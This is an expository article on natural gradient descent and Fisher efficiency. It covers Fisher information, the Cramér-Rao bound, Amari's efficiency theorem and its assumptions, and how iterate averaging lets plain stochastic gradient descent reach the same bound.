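# Natural gradient descent and Fisher efficiency: what Amari's theorem guarantees for neural networks

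## Estimation, Fisher information and stochastic gradient descent

Natural gradient descent fits the parameters of a statistical model, such as a neural network, to data. Like ordinary gradient descent, it changes the parameters step by step to lower the model's error. But before each step, it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the model's predictions change with its parameters. Shun-ichi Amari introduced the method in the 1990s and proved that, under certain conditions, it is Fisher-efficient, meaning that with enough examples its estimates are as accurate as those of any other method.

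Researchers often cite this result as a reason to train neural networks with natural gradients. The question here is whether natural gradient descent really extracts as much from each example as any method could, and whether that holds for neural networks. The theorem does not settle whether natural gradient descent optimises faster, because a method could use data optimally and still need a great deal of computing time. It also does not settle whether natural gradients lead to a network that does better on new data than others that fit the training set equally well.

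### A network as a statistical model

Amari's theorem is about statistical models, so applying it to a neural network requires treating the network as one. A network with parameters θ (its n weights and biases) maps an input x to an output f(x, θ), and this output specifies a probability distribution over the possible labels y. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on curvature matrices, works through the two usual cases. The squared error ½‖y − f(x, θ)‖² is, up to a constant, the negative log-probability of y under a Gaussian with mean f(x, θ) and unit covariance. The cross-entropy loss used in classification is the negative log-probability of the correct class under a categorical distribution, whose probabilities are the exponentiated outputs rescaled to sum to one.

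Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, points out that, more generally, a loss L defines such a distribution whenever exp(−L) has the same finite integral over y for every network output. Nearly any practitioner can therefore claim to have a probability model. However, using squared error in this form means assuming noise of variance one, which real regression data need not have.

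The likelihood is the probability p(y | x, θ) viewed as a function of θ, with the data fixed. The log-likelihood is its logarithm summed over the examples, and the maximum likelihood estimator is the θ that maximises this sum. Since the loss on one example is −log p(y | x, θ), maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the average training loss.

The training loss is an estimate of the expected loss h(θ), the average over the whole distribution that produced the data. Dangel and colleagues show that minimising h is equivalent to minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the data distribution to the model's. This divergence is the average log-ratio of the probabilities under the two distributions, and it is zero only when they agree. The symbol θ* denotes the parameters that minimise h.

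### Four matrices that agree at the optimum

The Fisher information matrix is

F(θ) = E[ ∇log p(y | x, θ) ∇log p(y | x, θ)ᵀ ],

where the inputs x come from the data and the labels y come from the model itself. Under the model's own labels the gradient of the log-likelihood averages to zero, because the probabilities sum to one whatever θ is. F is therefore the covariance of that gradient.

Geometrically, F also measures how much the model's distribution changes when its parameters change. If the parameters move by a small amount d, the KL divergence between the new and old distributions is approximately ½ dᵀF d. The larger F is, the more a small change in the parameters alters the predictions, and the less data is needed to estimate the parameters accurately. When F is small, many parameter values explain the data about equally well.

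The second derivative of −log p equals the outer product of the log-likelihood gradient minus ∇²p / p. When the labels are drawn from the model, the average of ∇²p / p is the second derivative of the total probability, which is zero because the total probability is always one. The average of the outer product is F, so F's two roles are connected: it is also the average second-derivative matrix of the loss under the model's own labels. *FIT* (2022), a paper on measuring model sensitivity, gives the derivation step by step.

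Three other matrices look much like F but use the labels in the data:

- The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss h.
- The gradient noise covariance is the covariance of single-example gradients around their mean.
- The empirical Fisher is the average outer product of the loss gradients at the observed labels.

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, express the empirical Fisher as the gradient noise covariance plus the outer product of the mean gradient with itself. They also warn that "empirical Fisher" has two meanings. Authors close to statistics, including Amari, use it for F computed on the observed inputs with labels from the model, whereas machine-learning papers usually mean the version with observed labels.

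If the problem is realizable, the model reproduces the data distribution exactly at θ*. Averaging over the model's labels then gives the same result as averaging over the data's labels, so F equals the empirical Fisher. F also equals H, because F can be written as an average of second derivatives. The mean gradient is zero at the minimum θ*, so the gradient noise covariance equals the empirical Fisher too, and therefore also F and H.

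A coin makes this concrete. Let q be its true probability of heads and p the model's single parameter. The log-likelihood of one flip has gradient (y − p) / (p(1 − p)), with y = 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the four "matrices" are just numbers. For a fair coin (q = 0.5) they are:

| Matrix | Formula | At p = 0.9 | At p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher information F | 1 / (p(1 − p)) | 11.1 | 4 |
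| Hessian H | q/p² + (1 − q)/(1 − p)² | 50.6 | 4 |
| Empirical Fisher | q/p² + (1 − q)/(1 − p)² | 50.6 | 4 |
| Gradient noise covariance | q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p))² | 30.9 | 4 |

(H and the empirical Fisher agree everywhere in this example only because the probability of each outcome is linear in p. In general they differ.)

F, H and the gradient noise covariance differ widely away from the optimum, and when the model is wrong they can differ even at the optimum. *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the mean of some data is estimated by squared error, which assumes unit variance. F and H are both the identity matrix, but the gradient noise covariance is the covariance of the data, which need not be the identity. More data does not remove the difference, because the model finds the right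 mean but still assumes the wrong noise covariance, so the true distribution is not realizable.

Thomas and colleagues also bound the distances between F, H and the uncentred gradient covariance by a divergence between the data and the model. This divergence tracks the loss poorly, because it can become enormous when the model gives far too little probability to a single outcome. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that the matrices are close.

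In an actual network, the Hessian and the gradient covariance seem to agree only partially. *Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers* (2026) compares them in the attention layers of a small Transformer. The spaces spanned by their top five eigenvectors overlapped by 0.75 to 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match, but the overlap was only about 0.1 for the eigenvectors ranked 180 to 200.

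### The best possible accuracy

An estimator is any rule that turns data into a guess at the parameters. It is unbiased if its guesses average out to the truth over many repetitions of the data collection. For an unbiased estimator θ̂ computed from k independent examples, the Cramér-Rao bound is

E[ (θ̂ − θ*)(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ ] ≥ F(θ*)⁻¹ / k.

The matrix inequality means that the error variance of any weighted combination of the parameters is at least the value given by the right-hand side. F is the information in one example, and k independent examples contain k times as much. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, add that if F is invertible, the maximum likelihood estimator attains the bound as k grows, and its errors become Gaussian. In many networks, F is not invertible at some parameter values.

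An estimator is efficient if it attains the bound, and Fisher-efficient if its error covariance approaches the bound as the number of examples grows. An estimator with twice the minimum variance needs twice as many examples for the same accuracy. For the coin, the minimum variance is q(1 − q)/k. The proportion of heads in k flips has this variance, so only a biased estimator could have lower variance.

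That last condition weakens the bound as evidence that no method could do better. Gradient descent from an arbitrary starting point is generally biased at any finite k, so the bound does not strictly cover it. Biased estimators can also beat the bound. For example, always guessing 0.5 for a coin's probability of heads gives zero error when the coin is fair.

That guess is useless for other coins, but the statistician Joseph Hodges found a subtler example. His estimator for the mean of a Gaussian with unit variance equals the sample mean, unless the sample mean lies within k^(−1/4) of zero, in which case the estimate is zero. In the limit, it matches the Cramér-Rao bound at every nonzero true mean and beats it when the true mean is zero. Statisticians call such estimators superefficient.

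The rule can do badly when the true mean is close to zero but not equal to it. If the mean is ½k^(−1/4), the rule nearly always returns zero, so its squared error is about √k/4 times the bound, a factor that grows without limit as k increases. *Superefficiency from the Vantage Point of Computability* (2008) recounts how Lucien Le Cam proved that superefficient estimators generally do badly at nearby parameter values, and how this line of work culminated in Jaroslav Hájek's local asymptotic minimax theorem.

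The theorem concerns an estimator's worst expected error over all parameters within c/√k of the true value, which is roughly the smallest difference between parameters that can be detected from k examples. The limit is taken as k goes to infinity, and then c. In the version that *Is Temporal Difference Learning Optimal?* (2020) gives, the best achievable result is that of a Gaussian error with covariance F⁻¹/k. This matches the Cramér-Rao limit, but it applies to every estimator, biased or not. It is the sounder form of the claim that an efficient method uses data as well as any method could.

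*Asymptotic Optimality in Stochastic Optimization* (2016) extends the theorem to optimisation from random samples. For smooth problems with a single well-behaved minimum, Jiang and Pananjady (2026), in *Instance-optimal stochastic convex optimization*, write the limiting covariance as H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹ / k, where Σ is the gradient noise covariance at the optimum. In a realizable problem, H and Σ both equal F, so the limiting covariance is F⁻¹/k.

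These results hold in the limit of many examples, and reaching that limit can take a lot of data. Jiang and Pananjady simulated a two-parameter problem, with 20 times as much curvature in one direction as in the other, and solved it with a standard method that is optimal in the limit. The errors began to resemble the theory's predictions only after about a million samples. Another of their algorithms came within a constant factor of the asymptotic limit with far fewer samples, so the problem itself did not require that many. Two asymptotically optimal methods can therefore perform very differently on the amount of data available in practice.

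### From parameters to loss

Few people who train networks care about the parameters themselves. They care about the loss, and Martens converts the one into the other. Near θ* the gradient of h is zero, so the excess loss is approximately a quadratic:

h(θ̂) − h(θ*) ≈ ½ (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ*).

Taking the average brings in the error covariance, which for an efficient estimator is F⁻¹/k:

E[h(θ̂)] − h(θ*) ≈ ½ tr(H F⁻¹) / k = n / (2k).

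The last step uses realizability, which makes H equal to F. Multiplying one by the inverse of the other therefore gives the n-by-n identity matrix, whose trace is n. The derivation also assumes that the neglected cubic terms shrink faster than 1/k. Martens notes that this can fail if the estimates occasionally land extremely far from θ*. Confining the parameters to a bounded region is one way to prevent that.

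Each parameter adds 1/(2k) to the excess loss after k examples, regardless of what the parameter does or how it is expressed. For the coin, which has one parameter, the excess loss after k flips is about 1/(2k), whether the coin is fair or heavily biased. A model with a million parameters and ten million examples would have an excess loss of 0.05. If a network has more parameters than examples, the formula gives an excess loss above 0.5, where the quadratic approximation is probably no longer trustworthy.

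### Stochastic gradient descent

The maximum likelihood estimator attains these limits, but computing it usually means going back over the whole data set many times. Stochastic gradient descent works with one example at a time:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − αₖ gₖ.

Here gₖ is the gradient of the loss on the current example, or often the average over a small batch, and αₖ is the step size. Nihat Ay's *From the Euclidean to the Natural* traces stochastic gradient descent in neural networks through the work of Bernard Widrow in 1963, Amari in 1967, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams in 1986. The method is now the main tool for training neural networks. Natural gradient descent replaces gₖ with F⁻¹gₖ.

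It is not obvious that such a method could be efficient, since it uses each example once and then throws it away. For the coin, though, it works perfectly. Multiplying the gradient by F⁻¹ = p(1 − p) cancels the denominator, and with step size 1/k the update on the k-th flip becomes

pₖ = pₖ₋₁ + (yₖ − pₖ₋₁) / k.

This is the formula for a running average. After k flips the estimate equals the proportion of heads, which is the maximum likelihood estimate, so discarding the flips along the way does not make it less accurate. Its variance equals the Cramér-Rao limit.

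Plain gradient descent with steps that shrink as 1/k does worse. Martens's formula for quadratic losses gives it an eventual variance of F/((2F − 1)k), compared with the optimal 1/(Fk). To reach the same accuracy, it would need about 2.3 times as many flips for a fair coin and about 5.8 times as many for a coin that lands heads one time in ten. With a single parameter, rescaling the step would fix this if the right scale were known in advance. With many parameters, the right scale differs between directions, so no single scale works for all of them.

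The comparison with the Cramér-Rao bound assumes that every step uses a fresh example. Amari and colleagues describe this kind of online learning as sequential estimation, in which k counts both steps and examples. Much neural network training instead makes repeated passes over a fixed data set. Martens explains that once examples start to repeat, progress towards the true parameters slows and eventually stops, while the training loss may fall faster than the bound allows. Any extra speed is overfitting, because the loss on new data cannot fall that fast.

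The same is true of the coin example. After 100 flips of a fair coin, the estimate is typically off by about 0.05. A second pass over the same 100 flips, with the step size still shrinking as 1/k, ends at exactly the same estimate.

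## 1967 to 1998: Amari's natural gradient and the proof of its efficiency

Amari began analysing stochastic gradient descent three decades before proving the efficiency theorem, in a 1967 paper on the theory of adaptive pattern classifiers. These machines adjust a vector of weights slightly after every example. Amari proved that if the expected loss has a single minimum, the weights converge to their best values, even when no weights can classify every example correctly. Amari also analysed the speed and accuracy of convergence and found that improving one worsens the other.

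### Speed against accuracy

Consider a model with one parameter, close enough to its optimum θ* for the expected loss to be quadratic, with curvature (second derivative) a. The gradient on one example is then a(θ − θ*) plus noise. Let s be the variance of that noise. If the step size is a constant ε, each step multiplies the existing error by 1 − εa and adds new noise of variance ε²s. The expected squared error v therefore follows

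vₖ₊₁ = (1 − εa)² vₖ + ε² s,

and it levels off at about εs / (2a). Getting there takes a multiple of 1/(εa) steps. For a fair coin, a and s are both 4. With a step size of 0.01, the error left over from the starting guess shrinks by a factor of e every 25 flips, but the estimate goes on wandering by about 0.07. With a step size of 0.001 it wanders by only 0.02, and the starting error takes ten times as long to disappear.

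Chess ratings involve the same compromise. Murata (2023), in *Statistical Analysis of On-line Learning*, treats the Elo rating system as stochastic gradient descent with a constant step. The parameters are the players' ratings, scaled so that a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and more if the result was unexpected. The step size is twice as large for novices as for professionals, so novices' ratings adapt faster but are less steady.

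A constant step makes sense for chess, because players improve and decline. If the target stays where it is, the steps have to shrink for the error to vanish. With steps of c/k the recursion becomes

vₖ₊₁ = (1 − ca/k)² vₖ + c² s / k².

Suppose that v eventually behaves like A/k for some constant A. The left side is then A/(k + 1), which is about A/k − A/k². The largest terms on the right are A/k − 2caA/k² + c²s/k². Matching the 1/k² terms gives A(2ca − 1) = c²s, so

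vₖ ≈ c² s / ((2ca − 1) k).

Leen, Schottky and Saad, in *Two Approaches to Optimal Annealing*, reach the same formula by tracking the whole probability distribution of the weights. The best choice of c is 1/a, which makes the variance s/(a²k). In a realizable problem s equals a, so the variance is 1/(ak), the Cramér-Rao limit.

The formula fails when ca is ½ or less, because of the error left over from the starting point. The steps c/k add up to about c log k, so this error shrinks in proportion to k^(−ca), and its square in proportion to k^(−2ca). If ca is below ½, the squared error shrinks more slowly than 1/k and eventually exceeds the contribution from noise. At exactly ½, the variance falls as log k / k. With ca = 0.05, halving the squared error takes about 1,000 times as many examples.

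### One step size for many directions

With many parameters, the cost of using a single c depends on how much the curvature differs between directions.

Take two unrelated quantities, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other with a standard deviation of 1, and estimate both their means from a stream of paired measurements. For a Gaussian with known variance, the curvature is one over the variance, so the curvatures here are 100 and 1. The problem is realizable, so the noise variances are also 100 and 1. The excess loss in each direction is half the curvature times the error variance:

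½ (ca)² / ((2ca − 1) k).

| Step constant | Curvature 100 | Curvature 1 | Total excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 25.1/k | 0.5/k | 25.6/k |
| c = 0.55 | 13.9/k | 1.5/k | 15.4/k |
| c = 0.01 | 0.5/k | falls only as k^(−0.02) | falls only as k^(−0.02) |
| c = 1/a in each direction | 0.5/k | 0.5/k | 1/k |

Even with the best single value of c, about 0.55, the method needs 15 times as many examples as an efficient one. This figure is optimistic because the squared starting error in the flat direction shrinks as k^(−1.1), barely faster than the noise. After a million examples, that squared error has fallen only about four times as far as 1/k has.

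Early steps cause a separate problem. With c = 1, step k multiplies the error in the steep direction by 1 − 100/k. The first step makes the error 99 times larger, and by the 49th it has grown by a factor of about 5 × 10²⁸. If the loss were exactly quadratic, the hundredth step would reduce this error to zero. But a network's loss is quadratic only close to the optimum, so training would fail long before that step.

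Martens avoids the explosion by using steps of roughly 1/(k + k₀), where the offset k₀ must be about as large as the ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures. The offset slows progress in the flat direction. With k₀ = 100, about 0.8% of the starting loss in that direction remains after 1,000 steps. If all the curvatures were equal, an offset of 1 would be enough, and about a millionth of that loss would remain.

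The gap widens with the number of parameters. Martens considers curvatures of 1, 2, ..., n, for which the excess loss of plain gradient descent grows as n²/k. For n = 1,000 and c = 1, the excess loss is about 125,000/k, compared with 500/k for an efficient method. Reducing c would at most halve plain gradient descent's excess loss, because c has to stay above ½ for the flattest direction.

Curvature can be uneven even for a single artificial neuron. In 1996, Amari derived a formula for F for a neuron with Gaussian inputs. F has one eigenvalue along the weight vector and another for every direction at right angles to it. If the weight vector has length 10, the second eigenvalue is roughly 80 times the first. The neuron's output is then close to its maximum or minimum for most inputs, so lengthening the weight vector changes the output little, while rotating it changes which inputs give high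 outputs and which give low ones.

Leen and colleagues analysed a two-layer network whose output is the sum of its hidden units and which learns from noisy examples generated by another network of the same kind. Their eigenvalues imply that the largest curvature is about 14 times the smallest for two hidden units and 66 times for ten. The smallest c that preserves the 1/k rate is about 7.5 times larger for two or more hidden units than for one. The amount of noise in the examples affects neither this threshold nor the best c. Leen and colleagues caution that networks often take prohibitively long to reach the asymptotic regime, the late phase in which these formulas apply.

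### Steepest descent measured by F

Multiplying the gradient by a matrix, called a preconditioner, can give each direction its own step size. Amari's 1967 paper showed that stochastic gradient learning works with any positive-definite preconditioner, but left open which one to use. Amari answered that question in *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces* (1996) by reconsidering what "steepest descent" means.

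The direction of steepest descent is the one that lowers the loss most for a step of a given length, so it depends on how one measures length. Ordinary gradient descent uses the Euclidean length of the change in the parameters. Amari instead measures a small step d by dᵀF d, which is about twice the KL divergence between the model's distributions before and after the step. The problem is then to minimise the linear approximation to the loss,

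h(θ + d) ≈ h(θ) + ∇hᵀ d, subject to dᵀF d = r²,

for some small r. At the solution, the gradient of the objective must be proportional to the gradient of the constraint, so ∇h + λF d = 0 for some number λ. Solving for d gives d = −F⁻¹∇h / λ. The steepest direction is therefore −F⁻¹∇h, and F⁻¹∇h is the natural gradient.

In the example with two means, F has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so F⁻¹ makes the steps in the steep direction 100 times smaller. In general F also has nonzero entries off the diagonal, and then the step for one parameter also depends on the gradient with respect to others. In Murata's chess example, an ordinary update changes only the ratings of the two players in a game. With the optimal preconditioner, which Murata estimates from the games as they come in, the ratings of all the other players change too. This is reasonable, because a surprising win also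 tells us something about everyone the winner has played before.

Any positive-definite matrix defines a way to measure length, so the choice of F needs an argument. Amari argued that F is the only invariant metric on a family of probability distributions. Invariance means that the distance between two distributions does not depend on how they are parameterised. Replacing the data with a summary that keeps all the information about the parameters, such as the number of heads instead of the full sequence of coin flips, must also leave the distance unchanged. Nikolai Chentsov proved in 1972 that, for finitely many outcomes, only F and its constant multiples meet these requirements.

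The practical benefit is that the natural gradient does not depend on the units or coordinates of the parameters. Suppose that θ is a smooth, invertible function of some other parameters γ, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of θ with respect to γ. By the chain rule, the gradient in the new parameters is Jᵀ∇h and the Fisher matrix is JᵀFJ. The natural gradient in the new parameters is therefore

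(JᵀFJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ∇h = J⁻¹F⁻¹∇h.

Converting this back to a change in θ means multiplying by J, which gives F⁻¹∇h. Ordinary gradient descent lacks this property. In the example with two means, recording the first quantity in units ten times smaller would make both curvatures equal to 1, and ordinary gradient descent would become efficient.

Martens shows that this argument works for any matrix that transforms as F does. The empirical Fisher is one such matrix, so invariance of the steps does not single out F. The Hessian generally does not transform this way, because the curvature of the change of coordinates adds a term.

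Martens also shows that the invariance is exact only if the steps are infinitely small or the change of coordinates is linear. Otherwise, the discrepancy grows with the square of the step size. For example, a coin can be described by its probability of heads, p, or by its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the current estimate of p is 0.9 and the next flip is tails. With a step size of 1/10, the natural gradient step in p leads to 0.81, and the step in log-odds leads to 0.77. With a step size of 1/1,000, both lead to 0.8991 to four decimal places and differ by less than 0.000004.

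Early in training the difference can be large. If both versions start at 0.5 with steps of 1/k, and the first four flips are heads, heads, heads and tails, the version in p gives the sample proportion, 0.75, while the version in log-odds gives 0.12. After three heads the log-odds version's estimate is 0.95, where F is small in these coordinates, so dividing by F turns the single tail into a very large step.

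### The theorem and its derivation

Amari's 1996 paper applies the natural gradient to a network with Gaussian output noise, trained by squared error. A learning rule that keeps only its current estimate, and sees each example once, cannot do better than the best method with access to all the data. Amari asked whether any such rule could do equally well, and proposed

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − (1/k) F(θₖ)⁻¹ gₖ.

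The theorem is that this rule is Fisher-efficient:

k E[ (θₖ − θ*)(θₖ − θ*)ᵀ ] → F(θ*)⁻¹ as k → ∞.

The 1996 paper states the theorem without a proof. The better-known source, Amari's *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (1998), analyses the learning dynamics and also suggests that natural gradients might eliminate plateaus, the long stretches of training in which the loss hardly falls. Bonnabel's *Stochastic gradient descent on Riemannian manifolds* (2011) sets out Amari's proof of efficiency in half a page.

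Let eₖ = θₖ − θ* be the error and Vₖ = E[eₖeₖᵀ] the matrix of expected squared errors. Subtracting θ* from both sides of the update gives eₖ₊₁ = eₖ − (1/k)F⁻¹gₖ. Multiplying each side by its own transpose and averaging gives

Vₖ₊₁ = Vₖ − (1/k)( F⁻¹E[gₖeₖᵀ] + E[eₖgₖᵀ]F⁻¹ ) + (1/k²) F⁻¹E[gₖgₖᵀ]F⁻¹.

Near θ* the expected loss is almost quadratic, so the average gradient at θₖ is about Heₖ. In a realizable problem H equals F, which cancels the F⁻¹ in the middle term and leaves −(2/k)Vₖ. The average outer product of the gradients is also F near the optimum, so the last term becomes F⁻¹/k². The recursion is then

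Vₖ₊₁ = Vₖ − (2/k) Vₖ + (1/k²) F⁻¹.

To solve it, try Vₖ = M/k for a constant matrix M. As in one dimension, the left side is about M/k − M/k². Matching the 1/k² terms gives −M = −2M + F⁻¹, so M = F⁻¹ and

Vₖ ≈ F⁻¹ / k.

Every other solution differs from this one by a term that shrinks as 1/k², so the starting point makes no difference in the limit. The result equals the Cramér-Rao bound. The simple answer depends on the same matrix, F, being the preconditioner, the curvature and the covariance of the noise.

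The mean of a Gaussian with a known covariance matrix C provides a check. The gradient of the loss on an example y is −C⁻¹(y − θ), and F is C⁻¹. The natural gradient is therefore −(y − θ), and the update on the k-th example is

θₖ = θₖ₋₁ + (yₖ − θₖ₋₁) / k.

As with the coin, this is a running average, and its covariance after k examples is exactly C/k, or F⁻¹/k. In the example with the two means, the excess loss is 1/k, as an efficient method requires. The match is exact because the loss is quadratic and F is the same everywhere, neither of which is true for a network.

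### If the step is not exactly 1/k

The proof also shows how much depends on the step size. With steps of c/k, the recursion becomes Vₖ₊₁ = Vₖ − (2c/k)Vₖ + (c²/k²)F⁻¹, and the same method of solution gives

Vₖ ≈ c² / (2c − 1) · F⁻¹ / k.

The factor c²/(2c − 1) equals 1 + (c − 1)²/(2c − 1), so it is never less than 1. It is also the factor by which the number of examples has to increase to reach the same accuracy:

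| c | 0.5 or less | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed, relative to c = 1 | 1/k rate lost | 3.0 | 1.13 | 1 | 1.13 | 1.33 | 5.3 |

Steps that are too small do much more harm than steps that are too large. Larger steps also reduce the squared starting error faster, since it shrinks as k^(−2c). Murata, Müller and colleagues likewise wrote that learning from one example at a time is asymptotically as effective as learning from all the data only if the learning rate is appropriate.

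Amari's 1996 paper also proposes an automatic step size for moving targets, which grows when the loss is high and shrinks when it is low. Amari analyzes a target that the network can match with zero loss, and finds that the step size settles at 1/(2k) and the error falls as 1/k. But the analysis averages the update over the examples, which removes the gradient noise. With noise, 1/(2k) is the threshold at which the 1/k rate fails. Amari describes the result as optimal in order, which is weaker than Fisher efficiency because it doesn't require the right constant.

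Small batches do not reduce accuracy in the limit. Martens notes that if each gradient is averaged over m new examples, the error covariance after k steps is F⁻¹/(mk), the Cramér-Rao bound for mk examples.

### What later proofs added

Amari replaces several quantities with their values at the optimum and assumes that the parameters converge to it. Later work filled some of these gaps.

In 1998 Noboru Murata analysed steps of the form B⁻¹/k for any fixed matrix B, whether or not the problem is realizable. The best possible error covariance is again H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹/k, with Σ the gradient noise covariance, and using all the data at once gives the same limit. The cost of a poor B depends on the eigenvalues λ of B⁻¹H. The covariance between directions i and j is larger than it should be by a factor of

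λᵢλⱼ / (λᵢ + λⱼ − 1).

Setting B = H makes every eigenvalue and every factor equal to 1, so the optimal preconditioner is the inverse of the Hessian. The inverse of F is optimal in Amari's theorem because F and H are equal there. The formula also shows that the preconditioner does not have to be very accurate. In a realizable problem, if all the eigenvalues lie between 0.75 and 1.5, the excess loss is at most 12.5% above its minimum.

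Martens later gave a more detailed version for quadratic losses with constant noise, including the effect of the starting point. It requires every eigenvalue of B⁻¹H to exceed ½, the same threshold as in one dimension. In this setting the average of the parameters moves as it would without noise, and the noise only affects how far they scatter around that average.

Bottou and Le Cun, in *Large Scale Online Learning*, explain why a method that throws its examples away can match one that keeps them. Let θ̂ₖ be the parameters that minimise the average loss on the first k examples. When a new example arrives, the gradient of the old average at θ̂ₖ₋₁ is zero, so only the new example contributes to the gradient of the new average. One step of Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature, then gives

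θ̂ₖ ≈ θ̂ₖ₋₁ − (1/k) Ĥₖ⁻¹ gₖ,

where Ĥₖ is the average Hessian on the examples so far. The error in this approximation is of order 1/k². The best fit to all the data thus moves in almost the same way as a preconditioned stochastic gradient method, and it converges at the same speed.

The full proof is in Bottou and LeCun (2005), in *On-line Learning for Very Large Datasets*. It covers preconditioners that depend on earlier examples, as long as they converge to H⁻¹, and it keeps track of the small terms that Amari's derivation drops. At its core is a lemma about sequences of positive numbers that satisfy

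uₖ = (1 − α/k + o(1/k)) uₖ₋₁ + β/k² + o(1/k²),

where o(1/k) stands for any term that shrinks faster than 1/k. If α is greater than 1, then k·uₖ converges to β/(α − 1). For the natural gradient α is 2 and β is the trace of F⁻¹, so the total squared error is that trace divided by k. Léon Bottou later realised that the lemma extends a result that Kai Lai Chung had published in 1954.

Bottou and Le Cun also tested the prediction on a single sigmoid unit with 20 inputs, using up to a million synthetic examples. They compared Newton's method on the whole training set with a method that passes over the examples once and uses a running estimate of the curvature as its preconditioner. As the number of examples grew, the parameter errors of both methods approached the predicted line. For the same number of examples, their test errors were almost identical, but the single pass took much less computing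 time. The model fits labels of ±1 by least squares, so the experiment supports the general formula with H and Σ more directly than Fisher efficiency. Bottou and Le Cun chose the unit to represent the final phase of learning, and their proof assumes that the parameters stay in a region where the expected loss is convex and has a single minimum.

Bonnabel studied whether the parameters converge at all. The proof needs step sizes, such as 1/k, whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum. In outline, each step lowers the expected loss by the step size times the squared length of the gradient, while noise raises it by at most a constant times the square of the step size. Noise can therefore raise the loss by only a finite amount over all of training. If the gradient never approached zero, the decreases would add up without limit, which is impossible because the loss cannot go below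 zero.

This holds with probability one if the parameters stay in a bounded region where the gradients are also bounded. One of Bonnabel's theorems covers the usual form of natural gradient descent, which adds the step directly to the parameters. But it only guarantees that the gradient goes to zero. The parameters could still be at a poor local minimum or a saddle point, where the loss falls in some direction, so Bonnabel has to assume that they converge to the true parameters when deriving efficiency.

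The usual Cramér-Rao bound measures errors in whatever coordinates the parameters have, but another version uses F to define distances. Bonnabel conjectured that a natural gradient method would attain this second version if its steps followed the shortest paths under F rather than straight lines, and left the proof to future work.

### What the theorem assumes

Amari's proof relies on the following assumptions:

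1. **Fresh, independent examples.** The derivation treats the noise in each gradient as unrelated to the current error. If an example has already influenced θₖ, this is no longer true.

2. **A realizable problem.** The proof uses this twice, to replace H with F and to replace the average outer product of the gradients with F. If the model is wrong, F⁻¹ may not be the best preconditioner, and F⁻¹/k may not be the right limit.

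3. **An invertible F.** Without an inverse there is no natural gradient of the form F⁻¹g. Even the Elo model fails this condition. Adding 100 points to every player's rating changes none of its predictions, so F is zero in that direction.

4. **F known exactly.** The gradient can come from a single example, but F has to be the average over the whole input distribution, at the current parameters. Amari's formula for a single neuron provides this when the inputs are Gaussian. For a network with a fixed training set, Martens points out, it usually means a pass over all the data at every step.

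5. **Iterates that reach the optimum.** The proof describes what happens near θ* and assumes that the parameters converge to it. Martens notes that one can justify this for convex losses with suitable step sizes, but not in general for neural networks. A good local optimum might serve as a substitute, in which case something like Fisher efficiency could still hold approximately.

6. **Negligible higher-order terms.** The derivation treats the loss as quadratic and F as constant near θ*. The neglected terms have to shrink faster than those it keeps, even after averaging over rare runs in which the parameters stray far away.

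7. **Steps of exactly 1/k.** A fixed offset, as in 1/(k + 100), does not change the limit. A different constant multiplies the error covariance by c²/(2c − 1), and a constant step size leaves an error that never disappears. Steps that shrink more slowly than 1/k, such as 1/√k, do converge, but Leen and colleagues show that the squared error of the final parameters then falls only as fast as the step size.

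## From 1988: averaging lets plain gradient descent reach the same bound

Steps that shrink more slowly than 1/k leave the last parameter values noisier than they need to be. But the noise keeps changing, so much of it disappears if the estimate is the average of all the values visited in training (the iterates) instead of the last one. David Ruppert proposed this in 1988, and Boris Polyak arrived at the same idea independently. Polyak and Juditsky worked out the general theory in *Acceleration of stochastic approximation by averaging* (1992). They proved that the average has a limiting covariance of

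H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹ / k,

where Σ is again the gradient noise covariance at the optimum.

Murata found the same covariance for the best preconditioner, H⁻¹, but averaging achieves it without a preconditioner and so doesn't require second derivatives. In a realizable problem, this covariance equals the Cramér-Rao bound, so plain stochastic gradient descent with averaging is also Fisher-efficient.

### Where the inverse Hessian comes from

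It may seem odd that H⁻¹ appears in the result when the method never computes it. A short calculation for a quadratic loss shows why. Let eᵢ be the error after i steps and ξᵢ the noise in the next gradient, so that this gradient is Heᵢ + ξᵢ. With a constant step size α and any fixed preconditioner B⁻¹, the update is

eᵢ₊₁ = eᵢ − αB⁻¹(Heᵢ + ξᵢ).

Multiplying by B and rearranging gives Heᵢ = B(eᵢ − eᵢ₊₁)/α − ξᵢ. When these equations are averaged over the first k steps, the differences cancel in pairs and only the first and last errors remain:

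ē = H⁻¹B(e₀ − eₖ) / (αk) − H⁻¹ξ̄.

Here ē is the error of the averaged parameters and ξ̄ is the average of k independent noise terms. The covariance of ξ̄ is Σ/k, so the last term has covariance H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹/k, which doesn't depend on the step size or the preconditioner. The first term depends on both, but its square shrinks as 1/k², so it becomes negligible as k grows.

Because the parameters stay near the optimum, their gradients over a long run must nearly add up to zero. This happens when the average position is the optimum shifted by −H⁻¹ξ̄. In the example with two means, this shift is exactly the error of the sample mean, which is the maximum likelihood estimate.

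(Readers who look up the covariance in Martens's paper will find H^(−1/2) in place of the two outer matrices. This is a misprint, since the excess loss that the paper derives from the covariance is correct only with H⁻¹.)

### Larger steps, more noise, less correlation

Martens explains that the step size disappears because two effects cancel. A larger step lets more noise into each iterate. It also makes the influence of earlier positions fade faster, so successive iterates are less correlated and averaging removes more of the noise.

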